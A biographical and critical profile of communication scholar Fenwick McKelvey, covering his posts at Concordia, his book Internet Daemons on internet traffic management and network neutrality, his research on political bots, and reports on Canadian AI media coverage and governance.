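# Fenwick McKelvey: career, books and views on technology policy

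## Who is Fenwick McKelvey, and what posts has he held?

Fenwick McKelvey is a communication studies scholar at Concordia University in Montreal. He works on information and communication technology policy, the rules that governments, regulators and companies set for networks, online platforms and, increasingly, artificial intelligence. Much of his work deals closely with the technical workings of these systems. His best-known book, *Internet Daemons* (2018), is about the programs that manage data as it crosses the internet.

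*Fenwick McKelvey*, an author profile from the Social Science Research Council in New York, describes McKelvey as a frequent expert commentator who also intervenes in media regulatory hearings. He has commented for outlets including CBC television, *The Guardian* and *Wired*.

His early research grew out of a dispute over how internet providers treat their customers' data. Internet traffic management means speeding up, delaying or blocking different kinds of data on a provider's network. For example, a provider might slow file sharing in the evening so that video calls keep working. Network neutrality is the principle that providers should not unduly discriminate between kinds or sources of traffic. Most of the argument is over what counts as undue, since few people object to a provider blocking a cyberattack.

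The issue became public in 2007, when customers of Comcast, the largest cable company in the United States, complained that it was limiting their use of the file-sharing program BitTorrent. The American regulator ruled against Comcast, but a federal court overturned the ruling in 2010. In Canada, the same dispute went to the regulator, the Canadian Radio-television and Telecommunications Commission (CRTC). McKelvey was a doctoral student in Toronto at the time.

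### From Toronto to Montreal

McKelvey took his PhD in Communication and Culture, a programme run jointly by York University and Ryerson University (now Toronto Metropolitan University). His supervisor was Greg Elmer, whose Toronto Metropolitan University page lists the dissertation under 2013 as *Internet Routing Algorithms, Transmission and Time: Toward a Concept of Transmissive Control*. Data crosses the internet in small pieces called packets, and a routing algorithm determines where each machine along the way sends them next. Judging by its title, the dissertation treats the handling and timing of packets as a form of control.

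In *Ends and Ways*, an article from his student years, McKelvey (2010) described the Canadian internet as a patchwork of public and private networks managed by many institutions and pieces of software. Tensions rose, he wrote, once commercial providers began to manage traffic with sophisticated routing algorithms, and worried groups demanded neutrality legislation. He agreed with others that this was a question of public policy, but added that it was also a conflict between different kinds of code. If he is right, anyone writing a neutrality rule needs to know what the software is doing.

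He also took part in the debate he was studying. OpenMedia, a Canadian group that campaigns for an open internet, credited him and Albert Brady Curlew as the principal writers of a section on Canadian culture in its report on internet openness. The biographies in the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Internet Tree*, a publication on Canadian internet policy, list him as a PhD candidate at Ryerson and York. He came to his work on network neutrality with allies, and in his book he thanks OpenMedia's past and present members, along with several lawyers and researchers from the same small policy community.

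Little is documented about McKelvey's time between Ryerson and Concordia. In the acknowledgments to *Internet Daemons*, he writes that the book took shape under Elmer's supervision and that he was based at Ryerson's Infoscape Center for the Study of Social Media. He also writes that the project "really began" at the University of Washington in Seattle, where the communication scholar Philip Howard gave him an opportunity to work in the Department of Communication. He does not say when he arrived or how long he stayed.

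He also doesn't date his move to Concordia's Department of Communication Studies, where he finished the book. He does thank his "past two chairs" there and a class of students who read a draft, so he had clearly been in the department for some time before the book came out in 2018. He started as an assistant professor. *Fenwick McKelvey*, an early profile from the Centre for the Study of Democratic Citizenship, gives him that title and lists his subjects as algorithmic media, internet traffic management, and internet policy and governance. He was an associate professor by March 2022, and in 2024 he was also directing the department's master's programme.

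His current rank is less certain. Most biographies list him as an "associate professor", including LabCMO's *Fenwick McKelvey*, a research directory entry last updated in September 2023. A June 2026 byline in *The Walrus*, a Canadian magazine, gives his title as "Professor". That could reflect a promotion to full professor, or just the everyday use of the word, which covers all ranks. Concordia itself mixed the two in its March 2022 announcement about the Applied AI Institute, which calls both McKelvey and his colleague Tristan Glatard "associate professor" near the top and "professor" further down. The byline alone is weak evidence of a promotion, but the firmly dated evidence for "associate professor" is now about three years old.

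### The Applied AI Institute

McKelvey co-directed Concordia's Applied AI Institute, which does interdisciplinary AI research, from March 2022 until the university named his successors in February 2026. Most biographies still list this post first.

Glatard, Kash Khorasani and Nizar Bouguila, all professors in Concordia's engineering and computer science school, founded the Applied AI Institute in 2021, and it launched publicly a year later. Concordia University's *Concordia launches the Applied AI Institute* (2022) introduced Glatard and McKelvey as the new co-directors, while Khorasani and Bouguila stayed involved as founding directors. Glatard designs computing infrastructure for brain-imaging research. McKelvey, who came from the Faculty of Arts and Science, said at the time that "solutions have to be interdisciplinary."

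At its launch, the institute had more than 95 professors and 200 graduate students and was collaborating with eight research centres across the university's four faculties (Concordia University, 2022). Innovations of the World's *The Concordia Applied AI Institute (AI2)*, a promotional profile, later put the number of faculty members above 120. The institute's three research clusters covered the effects of AI applications on society, deep learning for medical imaging, and AI in smart cities, manufacturing and aerospace.

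The partners listed in the launch announcement were mostly large organisations, including Hydro-Québec, Thales, the National Bank of Canada, Ubisoft, IBM and the Quebec government. The announcement featured the Swedish telecommunications company Ericsson most prominently. Starting in 2018, Ericsson, Concordia and a federal research council set up three industrial research chairs. A 2019 collaboration brought in $1.2 million for 25 graduate students and postdoctoral researchers, and in 2021 Concordia researchers began training Ericsson's employees in machine learning. Much of this work is older than the institute, so the launch partly brought existing projects together.

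The institute's later partnerships show McKelvey's own interests more clearly. In September 2023 it partnered with Open North, a Montreal non-profit that helps governments and civic organisations with digital strategy and managing data. *Concordia's Applied AI Institute partners with Open North to advance municipal data* (Durand, 2023) described a plan for joint research, professional workshops and public events on how cities use data in their decisions. McKelvey said the partners would try to steer AI towards "civic technologies" that improve city life across the country.

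McKelvey also gave a talk with Alex Megelas, the institute's manager of research innovation and business development, on AI's effects on housing in Montreal and the institute's attempts at community-based action research. In this kind of research, the people who live with a problem help frame the questions and carry out the study. The announcement of the talk, Civic Tech Toronto's *Community-based Research and AI*, describes the topic but gives no results, so it is evidence only of what the institute was working on.

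On 11 February 2026, Concordia named Bouguila and Suchit Ahuja as the institute's next co-directors. Bouguila helped found the institute and has led it before. Ahuja, of the John Molson School of Business, studies how AI systems operate in organisations, public policy and communities. The university has kept its practice of pairing an engineer or computer scientist with someone who studies the social side. In *Concordia's Applied AI Institute appoints new co-directors* (2026), which may be generous to the departing directors, the university credited Glatard and McKelvey with setting up the institute's foundational research programmes, building partnerships and expanding its membership. It also said that they drafted the institute's guiding principles and that these still shape its research priorities and collaborations.

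Many web pages are out of date. The Canadian Science Policy Centre's *AI-driven misinformation across sectors*, which has one of the fullest biographies of McKelvey, still lists him as co-director, as does Policy Options, a Canadian public affairs magazine.

### Machine Agencies

McKelvey's other long-running base at Concordia is Machine Agencies, a research group on AI and culture at the Milieux Institute for Arts, Culture and Technology. The group studies how people come to see a machine as having agency, or the capacity to act. According to the Milieux Institute's *Annual Report 2019-2020*, the group aims to find out which cultural resources people draw on to define what AI agents do in particular settings, such as games or the home. For example, whether someone sees the voice assistant in their kitchen as a servant, a gadget or an eavesdropper depends partly on the stories they already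 know.

In December 2019 the group held a one-day workshop, with five expert speakers, on the idea of an "AI commons". A commons is a resource that a community holds and manages together, such as a shared pasture. The organisers worried that AI would otherwise end up in private hands and at odds with the common good, and they drew on Indigenous scholarship about managing shared resources. The same annual report mentions two large grants to McKelvey and Jonathan Roberge, of the Quebec research institute INRS. One was a four-year federal grant to study how AI is changing regulation. The other, worth more than $2.4 million, funded work with partners in Germany, France and the UK, evidently the comparative project now called Shaping AI.

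Since then the group has moved towards art and making things. Its exhibition *Machinic Encounters* ran in Montreal on the afternoon of 21 August 2025, as part of a digital arts forum. According to MUTEK Forum's *Machinic Encounters* (2025), the exhibition was meant to get away from the assumption that AI is a neutral tool for human use. George Kerasias built a fake Canadian immigration booth in which an AI system questioned visitors about their ancestry, language and loyalty and measured them against invented civic standards. Poki Chan and Karim Nafiz set a language model to monitor conversation for signs of dissent, and visitors had to get forbidden ideas past it in coded or ordinary-sounding phrases. Catherine Lejeune had planned a piece around a robot that never arrived, so she made the installation about waiting for it.

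Ceyda Yolgörmez curated the exhibition, and McKelvey does not appear in the credits. He was connected to it through his work with the group and through the Applied AI Institute, which he then co-directed and which was one of the presenters.

McKelvey is editing the group's current project, a book titled *Many, Many Machine Agencies*, with Yolgörmez and Bart Simon. In *Many, Many Machine Agencies Publishing Project Launch* (2026), Hexagram, a Quebec network for research through artistic practice, invited people to the project's launch at Concordia on 19 February 2026. The editors want a kind of cookbook. According to ISPR's *Call* (2026), each chapter should be a recipe for an encounter between people and machines, with a list of materials, instructions, reflections and warnings, in 3,000 to 4,000 words. The recipe could be a game or a thought experiment.

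The title mocks the search for *the* artificial intelligence, as if there were only one. The editors prefer to look at many kinds of machine, including old expert systems, robots and simulations, and to observe their agency in use instead of assuming it from a benchmark score. Readers are supposed to be able to reproduce the recipes at home, yet the editors tell contributors that they are "not looking for repeatable experiments per se". They want contributors to record the technical and material conditions that made an encounter possible. The editors had not confirmed a publisher when the call went out. Hexagram's *machine agencies* page lists two related workshops, or "cookout sessions", for April and June 2026.

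Descriptions of McKelvey's role in the group vary. The Canadian Science Policy Centre says he manages it, Policy Options calls him co-director, and *Fenwick McKelvey*, a profile from the International Panel on the Information Environment (IPIE), says he leads it. He signed an April 2024 email as "Coordinator" (McKelvey, 2024, *New Report*). That is the best title to use because it is his own and is dated.

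### Other affiliations

McKelvey directs the Algorithmic Media Observatory, the research group for which he and Roberge won their grants. The Canadian Science Policy Centre lists him as a member of the Canadian Disinformation Network; MoSAIC, a Montreal collective on AI and society; and two groups that study politics, the Groupe de recherche en communication politique and the Center for the Study of Democratic Citizenship. He also sits on the educational review committee of the magazine *The Walrus*.

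Outside Canada, he is one of the scientists on the International Panel on the Information Environment. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fenwick McKelvey* page lists him as an alum of its programme on democracy and technology. He has also kept up his early interest in networks. In *Internet Daemons* he mentions having played "a small part" in Canada's first open, public system for measuring internet performance, which the Canadian Internet Registration Authority led. In 2020 he gave a talk to a human rights group at the Internet Research Task Force, the research counterpart of the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the internet's technical standards. In his slides, *Internet Daemons* (2020) in the IETF's online archive, he describes bandwidth management as "a problem without a good solution" and asks whether human rights could supply one.

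## What do McKelvey's books argue?

McKelvey had doubts about a good solution at least ten years before that talk. In "Ends and Ways", the article from his student years at Ryerson, he sorts the software behind the network neutrality dispute into two kinds and concludes that neither solves the other.

One family follows the end-to-end principle, which the computer scientists Jerome Saltzer, David Reed and David Clark set out in 1984. They reasoned that only the sender and the receiver know what a message should contain, so the computers at the two ends should check it and the network between them should just carry the data as best it can. The other family, quality of service, lets the network's owner rank traffic and reserve bandwidth for some of it, so that a neighbour's film download doesn't make a phone call stutter.

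File sharing brought the two into conflict. BitTorrent cuts a file into pieces, which users trade directly with each other, sometimes over hundreds of connections at once. McKelvey cites a study that found peer-to-peer traffic made up 56% of all traffic, on average, across Africa, Europe and the Middle East in 2008 and 2009. The study came from ipoque, which sold equipment for controlling such traffic. Bell Canada slowed BitTorrent while selling its own music and films. The CBC, Canada's public broadcaster, had just started releasing shows by peer-to-peer, and Bell owned a share of the CBC's main competitor.

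McKelvey doesn't call any of this sinister, and he accepts that file sharing strains providers' networks. But he worries that a provider with the power to allocate bandwidth gets to decide what kind of communication the internet is for. He also advises neutrality campaigners to stop pretending to be neutral. A rule that protects uploading and sharing favours a particular kind of internet and needs more bandwidth to work, he argues, so campaigners should defend it as a political project.

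McKelvey thought that end-to-end software "might simply fade away as inefficient" if on-demand video became the main use of the internet, so the market might settle the matter before any regulator did. At the time, he was writing a dissertation on how traffic management software controls information and meets resistance. *Internet Daemons* (University of Minnesota Press, 2018), which is free to read online, covers both subjects at much greater length.

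### What is a daemon?

In *Daemons are the programs that run the internet*, an article for general readers in The Conversation, McKelvey explains that early computer labs used "daemon" for a program that ran in the background and kept the system going. The word comes from Maxwell's demon, a tiny creature that the physicist James Clerk Maxwell imagined guarding a door between two chambers of gas. It would create order by letting fast molecules through one way and slow ones the other. Michalis (2019), in *Fenwick McKelvey, Internet Daemons*, a review of McKelvey's book, says that computer scientists at MIT later wrote programs with this idea in mind and changed the spelling to mark the difference.

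McKelvey's other source is Oliver Selfridge, an artificial intelligence pioneer at MIT. In 1958 Selfridge proposed a system called Pandemonium, in which many small components, or "demons", would together recognise patterns (History of Information's *Selfridge's Model for Learning and Adaptation to a Complex Environment*). McKelvey sees the internet in the same way, as a huge number of small programs that react to each other's output, with no single program running it. Users get the combined result.

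McKelvey expects Unix purists to object to his use of "daemon", which to them means something that manages a printer queue on one computer. In the conclusion to *Internet Daemons*, he answers that operating systems now span many machines, so the word should have a broader meaning too. The objection doesn't apply to some of his examples. Sandvine, a maker of traffic management equipment, itself used "daemon" for the program that enforced the rules in its machines.

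### From the first packet switches to modern providers

The history starts with the Interface Message Processors (IMPs), the computers that passed packets around ARPANET, the American research network that came before the internet. In *Pandaemonium*, the book's fourth chapter, McKelvey identifies four jobs in a 1970 description by the engineers who built the IMPs: inspecting packets, queuing them, choosing routes for them, and gathering statistics while coordinating with other IMPs. He traces today's network software back to these jobs. In his account, for example, the modern firewall descends from the IMP's packet inspection.

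Even the early machines could behave in ways their makers didn't expect. In 1971 a memory error at Harvard filled one IMP's routing updates with zeros. The zeros marked Harvard as the fastest route to everywhere, so the other IMPs sent all their traffic there and the network collapsed.

Since then the equipment has become far more powerful. The IMPs tracked telephone lines carrying 50 kilobits per second. By the time McKelvey was writing, Saisei was advertising a product that could monitor five million streams of data, twenty times a second, on a line 200,000 times as fast. Older equipment mostly read the addressing information at the front of a packet, while deep packet inspection also reads the contents. McKelvey reprints a piece of open-source code that does this by checking whether the contents include the words "BitTorrent protocol". If the contents are encrypted, software can often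 still guess the application from the timing of the packets. One study he cites identified BitTorrent this way with 95.3% accuracy after about 200 packets.

He gives the old conflict new names in the book. "Nonsynchronous" optimisation leaves decisions to the ends of the network and accepts some disorder. "Polychronous" optimisation puts more software in the middle, where it sorts traffic into classes and gives each a share of the bandwidth. The terms are clumsier than the ones in his 2010 article, but they draw attention to timing, which is most of what the software controls. By 2018 he thought polychronous optimisation was the more prominent of the two, much as he had feared.

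### Flow control, step by step

McKelvey uses "flow control" to mean this software's power to set the conditions under which data travels, mainly bandwidth, delay, reliability and jitter (unevenly timed packet arrivals).

He shows it at work in a small experiment in the sixth chapter, *The Disoptimized*. He placed a used PacketShaper 8500, a traffic management machine from about 2002, between an ordinary Windows computer and the internet, where a provider's equipment would be. Then he used BitTorrent to download Ubuntu, a free operating system.

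1. The PacketShaper inspected each packet, working down a list of known traffic types until it found a match.
2. It put the matching packets in its BitTorrent class.
3. McKelvey set a limit of 50 kilobytes per second for that class.
4. After about a minute, the BitTorrent traffic fell to the limit and stayed there.

On the Windows computer, the download slowed down. An ordinary user could not have told this from a busy network or a bad router. The download was legal, but the limit still applied to it.

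Equipment often holds traffic to a set rate with a method called a token bucket. Tokens drop into the bucket at a steady pace, and each packet needs one to leave. If the bucket is full, a burst of packets can go out at once. If it is empty, they wait. A provider can give some classes more tokens than others. Cisco, the largest maker of network equipment, illustrates this with gold, silver and bronze classes that get 50%, 20% and 15% of the bandwidth. (McKelvey notes that Cisco doesn't explain what happens to the other 15%.)

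Canadian internet providers slowed their customers' file sharing. Bell told the CRTC that it limited file-sharing downloads to 512 kilobits per second from 4:30 p.m., to 256 from 6 p.m. and to 512 again from 1 a.m., then lifted the limit after 2 a.m. Rogers limited file-sharing uploads to 80 kilobits per second.

### The Comcast case

The book's most detailed case is Comcast's slowing of file sharing, because the American regulator made the company disclose how its system worked. *Pandaemonium* reconstructs the system from those filings. Comcast's cable network had less capacity for uploads than for downloads, and file sharers upload a lot. In May 2005 the company began installing Sandvine machines that examined a copy of the upload traffic from each local hub.

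The machines counted connections on which a customer was sending a file without receiving anything back. Each of five file-sharing networks had its own threshold, such as 150 connections for Ares and eight for BitTorrent. BitTorrent's was so low partly because Comcast estimated that there were about twenty two-way connections for every one-way connection. Above the threshold, the Sandvine machine sent forged "reset" packets, which normally signal that something has gone wrong and the computer should start again. The customer's computer then closed the connection. Comcast didn't mention any of this in its terms of service until January 2008.

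Comcast described its count of one-way uploads as "a useful proxy" for congestion. McKelvey points out that the company must have had many other ways to detect congestion. Its choice matters because it meant Comcast would slow down file sharers in particular whenever the network looked busy. This is his best evidence that a technical setting can amount to a policy.

After the public outcry, Comcast promised that by the end of 2008 it would have a new system that targeted heavy users regardless of application. When a local link was nearly full, customers who had used more than 70% of their paid-for bandwidth over fifteen minutes would get lower priority. Comcast compared this to missing a bus, and said that even a packet that missed fifty buses in a row would arrive only about a tenth of a second late. McKelvey replies that a tenth of a second is enough to spoil an Xbox game. That seems a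 bit strong, since by his own figures Xbox needs a response within 150 milliseconds. An extra 100 would spoil the game only if the connection already took 50 or more.

The case also raises a problem for the book's main metaphor. Michalis summarizes McKelvey's view as the claim that daemons, not the big technology firms, rule the internet. But Comcast chose the targets, the thresholds and the penalty, and the software applied them. The argument for studying the software in its own right is stronger when it does something its owner didn't intend. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, reported that Comcast's system also disrupted Lotus Notes and Windows Remote Desktop, two office programs that Comcast never listed as targets. McKelvey allows that the reports may have been wrong. If they were right, the software had probably misclassified office traffic as file sharing.

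### Buffering, pirates and gamers

The fifth chapter, *Suffering from Buffering?*, covers how users experience all this. Someone watching a loading circle can't tell whether to blame the provider, the router or themselves. McKelvey argues that advertising supplies an answer, and analyses five commercials to show how.

In 2007 Comcast put up posters in bus shelters declaring "We Own Faster" and calling the bus a "non-Faster" form of transport. A Rogers web page showed a video of a snowboarder that seemed to freeze just before a jump. The snowboarder then told the viewer that Rogers customers no longer had to wait. Providers sell relief from delays that they partly control, or as McKelvey puts it, Rogers "sells both the poison and the cure." This is a convincing account of the advertisements but weaker evidence of what customers feel, since an advertisement only shows what a company hopes they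 will feel. McKelvey knew of research that interviewed internet users but chose to work from commercials, and he says the five he discusses are a way to think through the ideas, not a complete catalogue.

McKelvey uses The Pirate Bay, a Swedish site for finding BitTorrent files, to test the limits of flow control. He had already studied the site for his master's degree. In *The Disoptimized* he describes two strategies. The site's founders first tried to spread file sharing faster than anyone could contain it, which he calls accelerationism. They made the site hard to shut down by handing more and more of its work to users, until the whole site took up only 90 megabytes and was easy to copy.

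Later they turned to hiding, or escalationism. After Sweden tightened copyright enforcement in 2009, The Pirate Bay launched IPREDator, a virtual private network (VPN) that encrypted customers' traffic and sent it through its own servers. McKelvey repeated his lab experiment with IPREDator switched on. The PacketShaper could now identify the traffic only as VPN traffic, and the download speed rose back above the limit. But IPREDator itself slowed downloads, from 80,000 kilobits per second to about 5,000 in a separate speed test.

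A provider could slow all VPN traffic, but it would risk angering the businesses that depend on VPNs, so users are protected more by commercial pressure than by the technology. Tactics that fooled a machine from 2002 also may not fool newer ones that recognise traffic by its timing. McKelvey wonders whether these tactics will just lead to better detection.

The gamers in chapter seven are a more hopeful case. Traffic management at Rogers caused problems for Canadians playing the online game *World of Warcraft*, which McKelvey treats as a mistake by the provider. Michalis explains that the fault brought the affected players together, and they went on to take part in the policy process. McKelvey uses the case to argue that hidden software can become a public matter once the people it affects find each other. Gamers may be unusually good at this, though, because they notice and care about small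 delays, and it is hard to imagine the same campaign over slow email.

### What does he want done?

McKelvey writes in the conclusion to *Internet Daemons* that daemons have become more capable but "have not become more governable." Engineers and economists still decide what counts as a well-run network, and they mostly think about efficiency, cost and reliability. He wants regulators to study the equipment and software themselves, with the public helping through complaints, information and advocacy. He also wants computer scientists and media scholars to develop ways to examine software that companies keep secret.

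Automation makes this more urgent because some companies already promise networks that will optimise themselves, and McKelvey fears that a political choice about whose traffic matters will then look purely technical. In his talk to the internet engineers, McKelvey (2020) added that policy forums could become "captured or politicized", which would weaken one of the remedies he proposed.

McKelvey is better at explaining why oversight is needed than at saying what the rules should be. He points out that Canada's neutrality rules still allow "reasonable" network management and asks what that exception might permit, but he doesn't say what should count as reasonable. Saisei's product can give every user an equal share of a congested link, whatever they are doing, and he suggests that this kind of equality might go further than neutrality. He drops the idea as unlikely, given who owns the networks,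 but it deserved more space.

The book won the 2019 Gertrude J. Robinson Book Award. Michalis calls it "well-researched and authoritative" and values the Comcast chapter for its technical explanation of network neutrality, since most writing on the subject is about law and policy. Her one reservation, a fair one, is that McKelvey assumes some technical knowledge. He also expects some patience with French philosophy, especially in the chapter on The Pirate Bay. She ends by suggesting that daemons could fight disinformation by demoting, delaying or diverting it. This is hard to reconcile with the book, because it would give new powers to software that McKelvey thinks is already poorly supervised.

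### *The Permanent Campaign* and after

McKelvey's earlier book, *The Permanent Campaign* (Peter Lang, 2012), is about online politics. He wrote it with Ganaele Langlois and his doctoral supervisor, Greg Elmer. In a permanent campaign, politicians keep using election methods, such as advertising and attacks on opponents, long after the vote.

The three had earlier published a 2009 article with Kenneth Werbin on commercial "web 2.0" sites. McKelvey cites it in "Ends and Ways" as an example of research on the software that shapes what people see online. He complained there that hardly anyone was studying the networking software underneath, and he tried to fill that gap with *Internet Daemons*. In the book's conclusion, he returned to the platforms and discussed the bots that spread political messages on them. His next announced book, the edited collection *Many, Many Machine Agencies*, moves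 further from networks to people's encounters with machines of all kinds.

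## With whom has McKelvey worked, and what did they find?

While finishing *Internet Daemons*, McKelvey also studied political bots with Elizabeth Dubois, a communication scholar at the University of Ottawa. Their work was part of an Oxford project on computational propaganda, the use of automation to manipulate public opinion. Philip Howard, who had earlier given McKelvey the chance to work in Seattle, was the project's principal investigator.

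### Political bots in Canada

McKelvey and Dubois (2017), in *Computational Propaganda in Canada*, asked what kinds of political bots existed in the country, who used them, what effect they had and whether Canadian law covered them. They collected tweets from the 2015 federal election, searched a year of newspaper articles, read government records and interviewed people who knew the field. They sorted the bots they found into four types:

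- Amplifiers make a message or an account look more popular. One account, @MapleLeaks, mostly promoted its own website and Facebook page.
- Dampeners drown out or discourage other people. The law professor Benjamin Perrin tweeted about a hashtag celebrating Prime Minister Stephen Harper's resignation and got one hostile reply. By mid-afternoon the reply had more than 1,000 likes and retweets, which he traced to bots.
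- Transparency bots publish information that helps hold someone to account. For example, @gccaedits tweets whenever someone at a federal government internet address edits Wikipedia anonymously.
- Servant bots do repetitive chores. Project Arachnid, which belongs to a Canadian child protection charity, searches the web for known images of child sexual abuse and files take-down notices.

The types overlap. The bots that went after Perrin did it by amplifying someone else's reply.

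The election sample contained 3,001,493 tweets with the hashtags #cdnpoli or #elxn42, posted between 1 September and 19 October 2015. McKelvey and Dubois manually checked the accounts that tweeted more than ten times a day. At least five looked like amplifiers. These five averaged 131 tweets a day, mostly retweets, and produced about 1% of the sample. At least three targeted Harper. The researchers could not trace any effect on the election. They concluded that bots were active in Canada and "maybe" influential.

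Five is probably an undercount. The paper also describes a botnet, a group of bots under common control, that an analytics firm found during the 2017 British Columbia election. Its 280 bots each retweeted the same account just once, so a search for unusually busy accounts could miss them. McKelvey and Dubois couldn't tell whether the account's owner had paid for the retweets or the botnet had retweeted the account by accident.

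The newspaper search found 207 articles on bot-related subjects in 2016, of which only 29 dealt with political bots. McKelvey and Dubois concluded that Canadians were hardly discussing the subject, though they warned that reporters use the word "bot" inconsistently, which makes articles hard to find. In a poster about the search, Uyanze and Dubois said a next step was to have a second coder check how the articles were sorted. The working paper gives no figure for agreement between coders, so the categories may rest on one person's judgement.

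BetaKit's *Canada must be proactive about policies that target political bots* credited the Canadian team with 12 researchers in nine countries and tens of millions of posts on seven platforms, but those figures appear to describe the whole Oxford series.

The paper's most concrete policy idea came from a scandal over automated phone calls. During the 2011 election, callers claiming to be from Elections Canada directed voters to the wrong polling stations. The government then set up a registry, run by the CRTC, for anyone who uses a calling service to contact voters. McKelvey and Dubois suggested extending it to commercial bot services. Elections Canada later received much the same suggestion in a discussion paper, according to CFJC Today's *Elections Canada suggests voter contact registry for 'bot' users on social media*. The discussion paper may have drawn on their work, but robocalls are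 an obvious comparison in Canada, and someone else could easily have made it. Dubois also cited the joint report to a House of Commons committee, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca.

A registry would mostly identify people who are willing to register. McKelvey and Dubois recognized this problem and asked how Elections Canada could prove that a party had paid for a botnet, and what it should do if a supporter bought one without the party's consent.

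The two later wrote a book chapter on classifying bots (2018) and a journal article on bots and Canadian democracy (2019), both listed on PolCommTech's *Political bots* page. McKelvey discussed their work in a phone interview for Radio Canada International's *Beware of bot-amplified social media trends, warns Canadian expert* (2019), saying the main lesson was to "be sceptical of social media analytics". He meant that retweets, likes and friend counts are a poor guide to how popular or important something is. His advice is still sound because it doesn't depend on knowing how many bots there are.

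### Who should moderate social media?

Two of McKelvey's other collaborations produced policy proposals. In February 2019, he wrote *How a standards council could help curb harmful online content* for Policy Options with the historian Heidi Tworek and the political scientist Chris Tenove. They called for a Canadian council on content moderation, the work of deciding which posts to remove or restrict.

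They argued that one platform can't solve the problem alone. When the large platforms removed users for harmful speech, many moved to sites such as Voat and Gab, which advertised themselves as havens for free speech. The council would bring together platforms with similar features, such as photo-sharing sites, to agree on best practices. It could also write clear definitions of harmful speech and deal with disinformation, according to the text published by IRPP, the think tank that publishes the magazine.

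In the boldest version, the CRTC would order companies to create the council, modelled on the body that handles broadcasting standards. Goldberg quoted this option in *A Canadian Moderation Standards Council*, a reply on his telecommunications blog, and said the proposal concerned him. One difficulty is that Voat and Gab had little reason to join, because they attracted users by moderating less than everyone else. A Canadian regulator would also find it hard to compel small foreign sites to join. A council might still have improved the large platforms, which most people use.

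Tworek developed the idea further in a later piece for Research Money. She wanted senior people from the companies to meet regularly with civil society groups, especially those working with marginalised communities, to discuss topics such as advertising policies, artificial intelligence and the treatment of content moderators.

The second proposal would bypass the big platforms. In November 2022, a few weeks after Elon Musk bought Twitter, McKelvey and Robert Gehl of York University argued in an article that the CBC "should build a Mastodon server on the global network," according to Current's author page for McKelvey. Mastodon is a social network that no single company controls. Anyone can set up a server and write its rules, and users on different servers can still follow each other.

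This fits McKelvey's earlier worry about who owns the equipment that carries public conversation. But a broadcaster that hosts its audience's posts also has to moderate them. A publicly funded broadcaster that deletes political speech would face complaints, and perhaps legal challenges, that a private company could ignore.

### Two Trudeaus and the computer

Since 2019, much of McKelvey's joint work has been about governments that both promote and use AI. "States of Computing", which he published with the media scholar Théo Lepage-Richer in the journal *Big Data & Society* in 2022, is the most historical of these studies. It examines how ideas about good government shape ideas about good technology.

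Lepage-Richer and McKelvey use Canada as a critical case, one that should be especially revealing about a wider question. It suits them because two prime ministers, Pierre Trudeau and his son Justin, took an interest in both intelligent government and intelligent machines. Pierre, who governed for most of the years from 1968 to 1984, was influenced by the media theorist Marshall McLuhan and used new communication technologies to try to restore central control over a decentralised country. Justin, who took office in 2015, turned to big data and AI.

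They describe the father's approach as cybernetic, meaning that the state steers itself using information and feedback, and contrast it with the later neoliberal approach, which relies more on markets. They conclude that theories of government shape AI as much as investment and computing research do. They also think these theories help determine which people, organisations and technologies count as intelligent.

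The comparison is good evidence that Justin Trudeau's government did not invent the idea of running the state through computers. It is harder to show that Pierre Trudeau's legacy influenced his son, because many other governments also took up AI in those years.

### Shaping AI

McKelvey's largest collaboration is Shaping AI, which studies how public discussion of AI developed in Canada, France, Germany and the United Kingdom. Jonathan Roberge of INRS was the principal investigator in Canada, and McKelvey was the co-investigator. Christian Katzenbach led the German team, Noortje Marres led the British team at the University of Warwick, and Donato Ricci led the French team at Sciences Po.

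Each team was to study public policy, scientific research, the media and public engagement, so that the researchers could compare these areas within a country and compare each area across countries. The researchers look for controversies and then for "closure", the point at which an argument dies down and people start to take one view of the technology for granted.

All four countries in the comparison want to be leaders in AI, as the Canadian team points out, so the study can't easily show what public debate looks like in a country without that ambition.

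### How Canadian newspapers covered AI

The Canadian team started with the media. Dandurand, Blottière and colleagues, in *Entraîner l'actualité* (2023), a report that McKelvey co-wrote, analysed 7,244 articles on AI published between 2012 and 2021 in *La Presse*, *Le Devoir*, *The Globe and Mail*, the *Toronto Star* and *Maclean's*. They used software to pick out the people and organisations that appeared most often, and to group articles by the words they shared, which gives a rough map of topics. They also interviewed 14 journalists. (They wrote the report in English and made the French version by running it through DeepL, an AI translator, and then correcting the result.)

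They found that newspapers treated AI mainly as a business story. Nearly 45% of the French-language articles ran in the business pages. The English articles lacked the data to check this, but the most prominent topics in both languages included finance, the Canadian economy and changes in the job market. Business, the economy and AI funding accounted for 2,526 articles, and another 2,010 covered possible applications, such as health care and transport.

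Coverage also followed a hype cycle. From 2012 to 2016, most articles explained what AI was and what it might do. Coverage peaked between 2017 and 2020, when controversies became more common, including those over Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google that planned a data-driven neighbourhood in Toronto, and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company. By the time coverage levelled off, journalists mostly discussed such disputes in terms of ethics, which Dandurand and colleagues think suited companies that preferred voluntary principles to laws.

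Reporters quoted computer scientists who worked on AI more than any other experts. No critical AI researcher appeared more than 40 times in the decade. Journalists also paid little attention to government funding for AI research, and none of the 14 interviewees treated the close ties between universities, companies and government as a democratic problem. Among other things, the team advised reporters to "follow the money" and use a wider range of sources.

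These counts are solid evidence of what the five publications printed, but not of what readers believed. The claim that coverage was too enthusiastic is less secure, because a topic model can show that an article is about investment but not whether the reporter was impressed. The report's summary relies instead on a journalist's estimate that new technologies get "wow" treatment 90% of the time. All five publications are based in Toronto or Montreal, the centres of the Canadian AI industry, so papers in Calgary or Halifax may have covered AI differently. The sample also ends in 2021, before ChatGPT made AI a much bigger story.

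### *Northern Lights and Silicon Dreams*

The second report, *Northern Lights and Silicon Dreams*, covers AI governance in Canada from 2011 to 2022. McKelvey coordinated the research with Sophie Toupin. When he announced it in April 2024, McKelvey gave four main findings:

1. Canada treats AI governance as economic and industrial policy, and the symbolic weight of its national investment dampens criticism of the technology and its risks.
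2. Governance is uncoordinated. Officials have no clear duty to consult the public and no effective way of feeding the answers back into policy.
3. Policy is largely silent on Indigenous rights and data sovereignty (a people's control over data about them), on the arts and cultural industries, and on AI's environmental impact.
4. The federal government is itself an important developer and user of AI, but current legislation has neglected this.

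A public register supports the fourth finding. It listed 303 uses of AI in Canadian government agencies, according to *The federal government's proposed AI legislation misses the mark on protecting Canadians*, which McKelvey and Joanna Redden wrote for The Conversation to accompany the report.

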